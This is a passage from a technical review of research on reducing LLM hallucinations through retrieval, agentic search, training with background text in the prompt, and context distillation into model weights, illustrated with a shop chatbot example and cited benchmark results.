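The system prompt reduced false sentences, but the unmodified and fine-tuned models also gave fewer correct answers with it, although the abstract reports that it significantly improved every approach. Without the system prompt, answers with retrieval averaged 23 words, compared with 78.5 for the unmodified model, so they had fewer chances to contain mistakes. Per 100 words, the unmodified model wrote about 1.1 false sentences and the model with retrieval about 0.4, which reduces retrieval's advantage from tenfold per answer to threefold. Most of the team worked at KIPLEY.AI, which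 sells the retrieval platform used in the test.

The main result is still believable because other work supports it. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) asked models 910 multiple-choice questions about events after the models' cutoffs, and retrieval raised one model's accuracy from 48% to 88%. Neither team tried pasting the relevant documents into the system prompt.

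### Legal assistants in 2026

Retrieval has not made hallucinations rare in law. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems, which paired two search methods with four answering models. The 317 questions were in English for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and in French for Luxembourg's civil code. The answers came from the team's earlier benchmark, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), which checks answers claim by claim.

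A claim counts as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it, so some hallucinated claims may be true. The study reports two main rates:

- claim-level rate = hallucinated claims / all claims
- answer-level rate = answers with at least one hallucinated claim / all answers

In the table, each cell gives the answer-level rate, followed by the claim-level rate.

| Search | Answering model | GDPR | Civil code |
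|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% / 4.6% | 45.8% / 17.9% |
| Keyword | Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% / 3.4% | 41.1% / 16.4% |
| Keyword | GPT-4 | 30.9% / 2.9% | 15.5% / 4.1% |
| Keyword | GPT-5 | 20.1% / 1.5% | 8.3% / 1.2% |
| Meaning | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% / 9.5% | 32.1% / 11.2% |
| Meaning | Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% / 4.7% | 13.7% / 4.7% |
| Meaning | GPT-4 | 20.1% / 3.0% | 9.5% / 3.3% |
| Meaning | GPT-5 | 36.2% / 5.6% | 22.0% / 4.9% |

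The two rates differ because long answers have more chances to go wrong. If each claim independently has probability h of being hallucinated, an answer with M claims contains at least one hallucination with probability 1 − (1 − h)^M. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer, and Mixtral with search by meaning made 6. Mixtral's claims were three times as likely to be hallucinated, but the formula predicts that about a quarter of each model's answers would contain a hallucination. The actual figure was close to a fifth for both. A lawyer who must check every claim would probably prefer GPT-5's longer answers, while one who wants to use the answer as it stands would see little difference.

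Das and colleagues also report strict rates, which count only contradicted claims. These should be lower than the ordinary rates, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict answer-level rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary one. The two kinds of rate evidently come from different checks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many claims were merely unsupported.

The better systems mostly used stronger answering models. Averaged across both laws and both search methods, the answer-level rate was 39% for Llama, 24% for Mixtral, 22% for GPT-5 and 19% for GPT-4. Keyword search and search by meaning averaged almost the same, at 26% and 25%, but GPT-5 did much better with keyword search and GPT-4 with search by meaning.

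The best system also depended on the questions. On 142 new questions written by a legal expert, GPT-4 with search by meaning did best, with answer-level rates of 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search had been best on the original civil code questions, but its rate rose from 8.3% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Das and colleagues call the rankings consistent. Llama did stay near the bottom, but the top of the rankings changed.

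The legal study has no condition without retrieval, so it can't show how much retrieval helped. *HalluHard* (2026) compares models with and without web search, using 950 multi-turn conversations on law, medicine, research and coding. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in just over 30% with it. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that search prevents a large share of hallucinations, though many remain.

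### When the model runs the search

In agentic retrieval, the model itself decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe this as a loop. The model's working memory M starts with the question. At each step t, the model can search, reason, use another tool or stop, and the software adds any result o to the memory:

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {o(t)}

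The model uses the enlarged memory to choose its next step. This helps when one search depends on the result of another. If a customer asks whether the shop has a replacement for the kettle it recalled last year, the model can first find out which kettle that was and then search for a replacement. But an early mistake can affect every later search. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) therefore separates cases in which the model searches for the wrong thing from those in which a sensible search fails to find the evidence.

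Ferrazzi and colleagues compared an agent with a fixed pipeline that included rewriting and reranking. They mostly measured search quality, not hallucinations. The agent scored higher on rewriting questions (55.6 on average against 52.8), but the fixed pipeline scored higher on reranking (49.5 against 43.9). The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. It also used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the fixed pipeline and took 1.5 times as long.

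The most worrying result for factual accuracy is that the agent searched for only 49% of the general claims it needed to check against Wikipedia. On finance and grammar questions, it almost always recognized when it needed to search. The paper attributes the Wikipedia result to unnecessary searches, but its own scores imply that about 94% of the agent's searches were justified. The problem was the searches it skipped, perhaps because the claims looked like things it already knew.

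Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 120 questions about 46,709 documents from Taiwan's historical archives. The model either controlled the search itself, as an agent, or received results from a fixed pipeline that used the same search system. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 4.21 and the fixed pipeline 4.12, a difference that could easily be chance. Without retrieval, the average was 2.31, so adding search made about twenty times as much difference as letting the model control it.

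The averages were similar, but the two systems' results differed widely on individual questions. The agent did better on 41, the fixed pipeline on 44, and they tied on 35. One question was about an edict relayed on a particular date. The software had split the relevant document in two, and the fixed pipeline kept only the half without the edict, so it concluded that no such record existed. The agent found the same half first, then put the date back into its query and found the other.

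On a question about how much customs revenue was "actually transferred," the agent switched to the total allocated. It added three transfers and answered 1,100,000 taels of silver. The fixed pipeline had the right document and gave the correct figure of 340,000. Every number in the agent's sum came from a real document, so a reader who checked only the individual figures would have missed the error.

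Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 compare each pair of answers with the passages they cited and choose the better answer. This raised the average to 4.36 but required running both systems for every question.

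## The case for training with the background in view

The last two sections covered text given to the model when somebody asks a question. A developer can also add text to the model's training examples. The reason is that supervised fine-tuning can itself cause hallucinations when the example answers contain facts the model doesn't know. If those facts are in the prompt during training, the model can read them there instead of producing them from its weights.

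### How fine-tuning can teach guessing

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the question "When does the shop open on Sundays?" and the answer "At 11:00." The model has never come across this shop. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss,

loss = −log p(answer | prompt)

which falls as the model gives the example answer a higher probability. If the model finds eight opening hours equally likely, it gives 11:00 a probability of 1/8, and the loss is about 2.08. "I don't know this shop's hours" would be an honest reply, but it isn't the example answer, so training makes it less likely. After thousands of such examples, the model may have learned to name an hour whenever somebody asks about an unfamiliar shop.

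Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short factual questions. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 of the model's answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size the same.

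The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it got more of the test questions wrong. The team fitted this formula to the results, with accuracy in percent:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a training set that is half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Longer training also reduced accuracy on facts the model already knew well. After training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably answered before if training stopped at the best point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. The best point came after 5 to 10 passes, when the unknown examples had done almost no harm. Training briefly is therefore much less risky than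 training until the model has memorized every example.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models to look for the cause. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the team trained on known facts only.

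Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new facts did more damage when the names in them resembled real ones. They taught the model which countries a set of invented places belonged to, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others random codes. Training on a million realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while training on codes never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 places, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of name and code, and 10.3 for realistic names. If fine-tuning only taught a habit of guessing, these losses should have been about the same.

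Their explanation is that new facts overwrite similar old ones. The model represents each place as a vector. When it learns a fact about a new place n, its score for an answer about an old place h changes by roughly

change in score = (step size) × (push toward the new answer) × (v_n · v_h)

where v_n and v_h are the vectors of the two places. Bergadena's vector overlaps with Milan's, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece. A random code overlaps much less with Milan and leaves it alone.

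This is good evidence that overwriting causes much of the loss. But it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing as well, because the team only tested the model on facts it already knew before training. A model that had started inventing opening hours for unfamiliar shops would have scored no worse.

A possible alternative to adding background text is to penalize the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues found that this cut the loss from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

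### What a text in the prompt changes

*Stick to What You Know*, whose claim-by-claim method came up in the first section, gives a precise condition for a safe training example:

C(R | P) ⊆ K

R is the example answer, P is the prompt, and K is the model's knowledge before fine-tuning. C(R | P) is the set of factual claims in R that are not in P, and the condition requires all of them to be in K. If some are not, a developer can meet the condition by removing those claims from the answer or adding them to the prompt.

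Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return the kettle I bought last week?" The example answer is "Yes, we accept returns within 30 days. Bring your receipt. The refund takes five working days." The developer can train the model on this exchange alone or with the returns policy in the system prompt. The policy includes the 30-day limit and the receipt requirement, but not how long a refund takes.

| Claim in the example answer | No text in the prompt | Policy in the prompt |
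|---|---|---|
| The shop accepts returns within 30 days | The model has to guess | The text supplies it |
| The customer needs a receipt | The model has to guess | The text supplies it |
| Last week was less than 30 days ago | The model can work it out | The model can work it out |
| The refund takes five working days | The model has to guess | The model has to guess |

The policy reduces the number of guesses from three to one, but the remaining guess may be the most harmful, because the example now rewards the model for adding an invented detail to a text it has just read. So the developer needs to check every answer against the text, not just attach a policy document to old examples.

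The text also changes the size of the gradient during training. The gradient on the model's score for the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. In the example about Sunday hours, p was 1/8, so 1 − p was 0.875. If the hours are in the prompt and the model reads them with 98% confidence, 1 − p is 0.02, which makes the gradient about 44 times smaller. Training should then store much less of the fact in the weights, where it could overwrite something else. This follows from the loss function, but none of these experiments measured it for a fixed text.

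### Cutting the answers down to what the model knows

*Stick to What You Know* tests the condition by shortening the answers, without adding text to the prompt. The team started with 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, and Qwen 3 4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters. For each factual claim in an answer, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. The claim counted as known if at least two questions drew an answer that matched it and no more than two drew one that contradicted it. About 79% of the claims passed. A stronger model then rewrote each answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

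The main test asked for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against Wikipedia.

| | Original answers | Answers cut to known facts |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Supported share of claims, refusals excluded | 36.0% | 56.2% |

The rise in FActScore overstates the improvement, because this version of the score treats a refusal as a perfect answer. Without the refusals, the second model would have scored about 52. The last two rows are more informative, and imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by half. This is probably better for a reader who can't check a biography. On a second test, with 500 subjects that the model knew more about, the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and refusals rose from 2 to 55.

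The rewriting had also added refusals to the training data, which alone could explain the model's new caution. A further experiment tested this with three training sets that had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, and differed only in the factual claims in the other answers. When the model already knew all of those claims, it refused 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were unknown to it, it refused 13, and when all were unknown, it refused 4. So the refusals had almost no effect when the other examples rewarded the model for stating things it didn't know. This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, in addition to overwriting facts.

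If training on claims the model doesn't know causes hallucination, supplying those claims in the prompt should prevent it while letting the example answers stay long and specific. *Stick to What You Know* doesn't test this. It also leaves open whether a model trained this way would become more careful when given no background text, a situation its training examples wouldn't cover.

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, come closest to testing the idea. They collected multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law that three small models had answered wrongly. Training on the correct answers gave an average accuracy of 35.6% on new questions. They then repeated the training with the same questions and answers, but added the knowledge needed for each question, written by GPT-3.5, to the prompt. Average accuracy rose to 42.8%. The test prompts apparently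 didn't include this background, so the improvement came from what the models learned, or avoided learning, in training.

Another of their comparisons suggests how harmful training on unfamiliar facts can be. They replaced the correct answers to the same questions with the wrong answers the models already gave. Models trained on these wrong answers scored 5 to 10 points higher on average, depending on the test, than models trained on the correct ones.

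Ren and colleagues' results support training with the facts in view, but they don't yet support training with a fixed text, because GPT-3.5 wrote a different passage for each question. The multiple-choice questions also gave the model no chance to decline, so the scores don't separate lucky guesses from knowledge.

### The problem with an identical text

The main objection to using the same background in every example is a piece of reasoning, and no experiment discussed here tests it directly. Suppose that every training prompt begins with the same text c, which gives the Sunday opening time as 11:00. A model could answer correctly by reading c. It could also learn to say 11:00 whenever the question is about Sundays and ignore c completely. Both methods give the same answers on every training example, so they have the same loss, and training has no reason to prefer reading. In the notation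 of information theory,

I(A; C | Q) = 0

where A is the answer, C the text and Q the question. The left side measures how much the text reveals about the answer to somebody who already has the question. A text that never changes reveals nothing.

Now suppose the developer writes eight versions of the background, each with a different Sunday opening time, and asks the same question with each. A model that ignores the text can do no better than give each time a probability of 1/8, so its average loss can't fall below 2.08. To do better, the model has to read the text, which can bring its loss close to zero.

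The objection shows only that a model could memorize an identical text. A pretrained model can already find an opening time in a short text, so its loss starts low and memorizing can reduce it only a little. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts slowly, which also suggests that a short training run might end before the model stops using the text. Memorizing is more likely in a long run.

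Nobody would notice the difference until the shop changed its hours and edited the prompt. A model that had memorized the answer would then still give 11:00 as the answer. Changing a fact in the text is therefore a better test than scoring correct answers. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses this design, measuring accuracy on a supplied document separately from how the model responds when the crucial evidence in the document changes.

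Removing the text would be a less reliable test. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a fact learned with other text in view can become tied to that text, so that the model recalls the fact only when the text is present. A model could therefore have memorized "11:00" but still need the familiar system prompt as a cue, and its failure without the prompt would look the same as if it had been reading the answer there.

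### Evidence that models drift away from the text

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that during fine-tuning, models can shift from using the text they are given to relying on what they already know. At intervals during training, they gave each model passages that contradicted well-known facts, such as one implying that the capital of France is Lyon, and counted how often its answers followed the passage. They call this measure context reliance.

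Before fine-tuning on TULU, a general instruction dataset, Llama 2 7B followed the text in its context about 30% of the time. This rate rose to about 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%. The same rise and fall appeared with three models and three training sets. The models' scores on ordinary benchmarks continued to rise, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the change.

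Goyal and colleagues then removed different kinds of examples to find the cause:

- They removed the examples that mentioned countries or capitals, about 5% of one training set. Context reliance on questions about capitals still fell.
- They kept only the examples that came with a text, about 30% of the set. It still fell.
- They removed the quarter of those examples that the model could most easily answer without the text. This time it barely fell.

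An example shows why the last change worked. A model asked which instrument Einstein played can answer from memory, so a passage saying he played the violin is redundant, but it needs the passage if the question is about somebody called Emmy. Early in training, examples like Emmy's have the highest loss and dominate, so the model learns to use the text. After that, the remaining loss comes mostly from examples like Einstein's, and the model can reduce it by relying on memory.

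The texts in these experiments differed from example to example, so the experiments don't test an identical text. But Goyal and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, a single training step on an example like Emmy's makes the subject's name alone a better predictor of the answer. With repetition, such an example can become one like Einstein's. An identical text would presumably speed this up, since the same facts would come with the same answers throughout. A developer could watch for this during training by measuring how well the model answers the examples without the text, but this check would miss a model that had tied its answers to the text.

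Their results also show that varying the facts has limits. They added examples with altered facts to the Alpaca training set, in a quantity equal to 10% of its size. The model then followed altered biographies more often, but was no better at obeying a request to give a famous quotation a different ending. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the altered examples had discouraged answers that matched the facts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) still recommends training on such examples for retrieval systems. It is safer for a shop to vary facts that the model has no prior belief about, such as opening hours, than facts it already knows, such as the capital of France.

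Lower context reliance isn't always bad, because the passages in these tests were false. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models reject a false statement on its own more often than base models do, but follow a coherent false passage about as often as base models.

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a related problem without any false text. They hid a sentence in a long irrelevant passage and asked eight open models to find it. Most of the fine-tuned versions made more errors than their base models. The errors largely disappeared when the team removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Llama 2 13B found 92% of the target words with the template and 96% without it. The fine-tuned models could still find the sentence, but the markers led them to pay less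 attention to what the user had supplied.

Wang and colleagues think the cause is that few training examples depend on text from the user. By their measure, 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular training sets do. They added a special marker to those instructions in training and to every question in testing. Accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations of model and training set, though by less than 3 points. The experiment put the text in the user's message, so it doesn't show whether models also learn to neglect a system prompt.

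### Training on texts that vary

These results suggest that a developer should use texts that differ between examples and contain something the model needs. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), from a team led by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, tests the basic recipe. The team trained three small models on 29,000 examples, with or without a relevant passage before each answer. In both cases it computed the loss only on the answer r:

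loss = −Σ log p(r_t | instruction, passage, r_1 … r_(t−1))

The sum runs over the tokens r_t of the answer. The passage influences the prediction, but training does not reward the model for reproducing it.

Models trained with passages were 5.5 points more accurate on average across 11 question sets when the test questions also came with passages. The gain was largest on questions whose passages contradicted common knowledge, where Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 75.1%. When the test questions came without passages, these models did about as well as ordinarily fine-tuned ones or worse. Training with background text therefore helps when the text will also be supplied in use, but could make the model worse when it won't be. In a variant that computed the loss on the passage too, the models recalled more without a passage but made less use of one when they had it.

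One result counts against the argument about varying facts, which implies that unfamiliar or false facts should teach reading best, since memory can't help with them. When the team tried this, average accuracy was 59.2% after training on the original passages, 53.6% after training on passages with false facts, and 49.1% after training on invented ones. This doesn't refute the argument, because the three training sets differed in other ways and most of the test passages were true. But forcing a model to rely on the passage isn't enough to teach it to read well, and realistic examples also seem to matter.

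The texts may also need to vary in how useful they are. *Contrast Matters* (2026) trained translation models with sample translations in the prompt. When given unrelated samples, a model trained only with samples similar to the sentence being translated sometimes copied one word for word. A model trained with both similar and dissimilar samples translated the sentence. By analogy, if the background always contains the answer in training, the model may learn to find an answer in it even when there is none.

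Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, or RAFT, builds irrelevant text into every example. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, designed it for models that will work with one specialized collection. A developer builds each example in four steps:

1. Take a question and the document d* that answers it.
2. Add several documents that don't help, called distractors. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses four, and for some collections draws them from the documents that belong to other questions.
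3. Write an answer that reasons step by step and quotes the relevant words of d* before reaching its conclusion. In that study, GPT-3.5 wrote these.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce the whole answer from the question and all the documents.

As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it, the loss for one example with k − 1 distractors is

loss = −log p(reasoning with quotation, then answer | q, d*, d_1, …, d_(k−1))

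Because the answer includes a quotation, the model has to reproduce particular words from the right document, which is harder from memory than naming an hour. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains on medical research questions, on HotpotQA and on writing calls to software tools. Since the training and test questions came from the same field, some of the gain could come from facts the model learned about the field rather than from better reading.

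RAFT was designed for retrieval, but it also suits a long system prompt, where most of the text is irrelevant to any one question. When a customer asks a shop's assistant about returns, the paragraphs on delivery, opening hours and gift cards are distractors. A developer could generate many versions of the shop's prompt with different policies and hours, ask questions about each, and require each answer to quote the relevant line. Varying the prompt this way would answer the objection to using an identical text, though none of these studies tried it.

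Training only on tasks that depend on a text can harm other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot model, on such tasks. The model became more faithful to the texts, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* found no drop on general tests, where its method scored 68.4 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 68.2, perhaps because it added passages to general instructions instead of replacing them with reading exercises.

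### A fixed profile with and without fine-tuning

A description of a person is another kind of fixed background. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, made models imitate the speakers at real court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions. Each system prompt contained a profile of the speaker, sample remarks, statistics such as how often the person asked questions, the meeting's topics and participants, and an instruction describing the role. GPT-5 wrote the profile from the speaker's 25 longest speeches. Three large models used either the system prompt alone or the prompt plus fine-tuning on transcripts, with and without labels for what each remark did, such as proposing a motion.

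Fine-tuning made the imitations much more convincing. The team trained a program to recognize each speaker's real remarks. With the labels, it accepted 26% to 38% of the remarks from models that had only the prompt, and 53% to 61% of those from fine-tuned models. A page or two about a person evidently leaves out much of how that person talks, which transcripts can supply.

Merrill and Srivastava also scored how well the simulated speakers' votes fitted the stances they had taken, which is closer to factual consistency than whether they sounded like council members. With the labels, fine-tuning lowered this score for all three models, from 0.89 to 0.70, from 0.93 to 0.74 and from 0.67 to 0.59. The margins of error were wide, and one model improved when the team left out the labels. Still, a developer who wants a chatbot to stick to the facts in its profile shouldn't assume that training it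 to talk like the person will help.

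## Training the background into the weights

The last section treated memorizing the background text as a fault, because a model that has memorized a text may stop reading it. In context distillation, memorizing the text is the goal. A developer trains the model to answer without the text as it does with the text in its prompt, and then removes the text from the prompt.

The same model plays two roles. The teacher has the background text c in its prompt, and the student doesn't. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

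loss = KL( p_teacher(· | c, q) ‖ p_student(· | q) )

averaged over many questions q and over every token of the answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. If the loss reached zero on every question, the student would answer without the text exactly as the teacher does with it. It would also repeat any error in the text.

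### One fact, from the text to the weights

Suppose the shop's background text gives its Sunday opening time as 11:00. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, describe a version called prompt distillation, which would handle this fact in five steps:

1. **Write questions.** The model reads the text and writes questions about it, such as "When do you open on Sundays?" The software samples at a high temperature, which makes less likely words more common, so that the questions vary.
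2. **Answer them.** With the text still in its prompt, the model answers, "We open at 11:00."
3. **Compare predictions.** The software runs this answer through the model with the text and again without it. After "We open at", the teacher might give 11:00 a probability of 98%, while the student finds eight opening times equally likely. The divergence at that point is about 1.94. At the word "We", the two make similar predictions, so the divergence is close to zero.
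4. **Update the student.** Training changes only an adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model. The teacher is the same model with the adapter switched off.
5. **Remove the text.** A customer later asks, "Is it worth coming at half past ten on Sunday?" The student has to recall 11:00 and work out that the answer is no.

The method differs from ordinary fine-tuning in the third step. Ordinary fine-tuning treats each word of the teacher's answer as the only correct one, so training on "We open at 11:00" makes "The shop opens at 11:00" less likely, although both are true. Distillation mostly changes the hour the model gives, with little effect on its wording.

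The teacher can also pass on its hallucinations. If a generated question is about parking, which the text doesn't mention, and the teacher makes up an answer, the student will learn that answer too.

### Whose answers the student practices on

In the steps above, the student trains on sentences that the teacher wrote. In use, it continues its own sentences, and an early mistake can lead to a situation it never met in training. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the student write the answers without the background text. The teacher, which has the text, then supplies probabilities for each next word.

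They also reverse the divergence. With v standing for each possible next token, the two versions are

forward: Σ p_teacher(v) log [ p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) ]

reverse: Σ p_student(v) log [ p_student(v) / p_teacher(v) ]

The forward version mainly penalizes the student for missing outputs the teacher might produce, while the reverse version mainly penalizes it for producing outputs the teacher wouldn't. Ye and colleagues argue that the forward version can cause hallucinations, because a student that can't fully copy the teacher spreads its probability too widely.

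The tests used instructions and lessons from past attempts rather than factual documents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% without a system prompt and 72.2% with one written for medical questions. With no prompt, it scored 75.2% after ordinary context distillation and 76.7% after the on-policy version. The test had 500 questions, so the last two scores differ by only seven or eight answers. The difference was larger for a smaller Llama model, which scored 71.0% after ordinary distillation and 76.3% after the on-policy version.

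### Distillation against fine-tuning and retrieval

Kujanpää and colleagues tested factual knowledge directly, using four collections of about 200 documents each from the Squadshifts question set, with 1,000 test questions per collection. The model wrote 30 training questions for every test question, without seeing the test questions. A fifth test used HotpotQA's multi-document questions. The table gives the percentage of questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

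| | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| Prompt distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 | 73.7 |
| Retrieval | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Distillation and retrieval | 88.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 77.8 | 82.1 |

On the first four collections, distillation beat fine-tuning by 7.7 points on average and came within a point of retrieval, even though the distilled model had no source text in its prompt. Fine-tuning needed about ten times as much training data to match distillation with 20 training questions per test question. On HotpotQA, distillation trailed retrieval by almost 6 points, perhaps because each training question covered only one document.

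Distillation still trains a model on facts it doesn't know, which can damage what it does know. On a general test of subjects such as law and physics, the original model scored 38.3%, the distilled model 34.0% and the fine-tuned model 31.9%. Kujanpää and colleagues almost eliminated the loss by training on far more questions in a single pass and mixing in general instructions that the student had to keep answering as before. That version scored 37.9% on the general test and beat retrieval on three of the four collections.

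Training the basic version took 24 hours on one GPU for each collection. Every test question had its answer in the documents, so the scores don't show whether distillation makes a model more likely to invent answers to questions the documents don't cover. The experiment also didn't test putting the whole collection in the prompt, because each collection had at least 250,000 tokens, far more than the model could accept.

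### Faster methods

A day of training is too slow when a document is needed the same day. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to take a document as input and produce the adapter directly. On SQuAD, this took less than a second per passage, and the resulting model achieved 82.5% of the score of a model with the passage in its prompt. Ordinary distillation took more than 100 seconds per passage and did worse. On a sample of 100, distillation reached 65% of the in-prompt score even with 100 generated questions and more than ten minutes per passage, compared with 87% for Doc-to-LoRA.

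Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the fast version could be treating every later question as if it were about the stored text. This bias may lead to hallucination. For example, a shop's chatbot might give the shop's own hours when a customer asks when the bakery next door opens.

*RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the slower process but uses reinforcement learning to train both the teacher that writes the practice answers and the student that uses the adapter. It measures word overlap with reference answers on ten datasets.

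| | Two datasets used in training | Eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| Plain distillation | 23.4 | 30.1 |
| RoDeL, best version | 44.2 | 47.8 |
| Document in the prompt | 46.7 | 42.5 |

On the eight other datasets, the trained student beat the model that had the whole document in its prompt. But the comparison favors RoDeL, because the other model had no training in answering such questions. The rewards also penalized the student for exceeding 1,024 tokens, so it may have learned to finish within that limit as well as to recall facts.

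The method gives each document its own adapter, so a large collection still needs a search to choose the right one, and that search can miss. When Yan and colleagues added this step for a set of research papers, the search put the correct paper first for only 32.2% of questions, and RoDeL's score fell from 41.3 to 24.1.

### Prompt and weights compared directly

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, compare the two places for a fact most directly. They test a model without the facts, the same model with the facts in its prompt, and a model that has learned the facts and no longer has them in view. Their main measure is the share of the prompt's benefit that training recovers:

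recovery = (score after training − score without the facts) / (score with the facts in the prompt − score without them)

In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model learned 50 updated facts, one after another. The better version of the method, which adds new units to the network, kept 99.8% of the model's performance on other tasks. It recovered 88.9% of the benefit of putting the facts in the prompt, so the prompt still worked slightly better.

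The average combines very different results for two kinds of questions. The model gave the updated fact correctly 95.3% of the time when asked for it directly, but correctly answered only 49.4% of the questions that required a further inference from it. For the shop, "When do you open on Sundays?" is a direct question, while "Can I collect my order before my 10:30 train?" requires an inference. Some of the errors on inference questions might also occur with the fact in the prompt, because the inference itself can go wrong. But a developer who tested only direct questions would greatly overestimate how well the model had learned the facts.

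Later updates can also erase earlier ones. To prevent this, Cortex keeps the old practice questions and has the model answer them again during each new update. With this rehearsal, average accuracy on the original questions and their rewordings stayed above 96% after 25 further updates. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% in the better version and 8.0% in the other. The software had frozen the weights that stored the earlier facts, but the new weights changed how those weights worked.

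Performance also drops when a model learns many things at once. Doc-to-LoRA recovered 95% of the benefit for single facts, but only 24% when it stored all 50 together. On documentation for 15 new Python packages, Cortex recovered 91% to 93% of the benefit on one model by training on each package separately, and 45% to 59% by training on all of them together.

The documentation test also gives some reason to doubt on-policy training for facts. On another model, Ye and colleagues' on-policy method recovered 41% of the benefit, compared with 66% to 74% for Cortex, which trains on the teacher's answers. The methods differ in several ways, but one possible reason for the gap is that an on-policy student trains on its own answers, which are unlikely to include a function name it has never seen. The on-policy method also compares only the words the student already rates most likely, and the right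 name may not be among them.

### When the text comes back

If the shop distills its policy into the model but leaves the old system prompt in place, the model's answers can become less accurate, even though the prompt only repeats what the model has learned. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, then gave the model the original text again. In eight of them, accuracy fell, and the model got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the text.

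The worst case among the question-answering tests was Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| After distillation | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| After distillation with the remedy | 74.7% | 75.3% |

The prompt had helped the original model, but it made the distilled model wrong on 15.7% of the questions that model had answered correctly without it. This can happen because the loss function only measures how well the distilled model matches the teacher when the distilled model doesn't have the prompt. Training also changes how the distilled model responds with the prompt, and the loss function doesn't measure that change.

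The remedy adds a second penalty that pulls the student's answers with the text toward its answers without the text. Across the 14 combinations, this reduced the share of overturned answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

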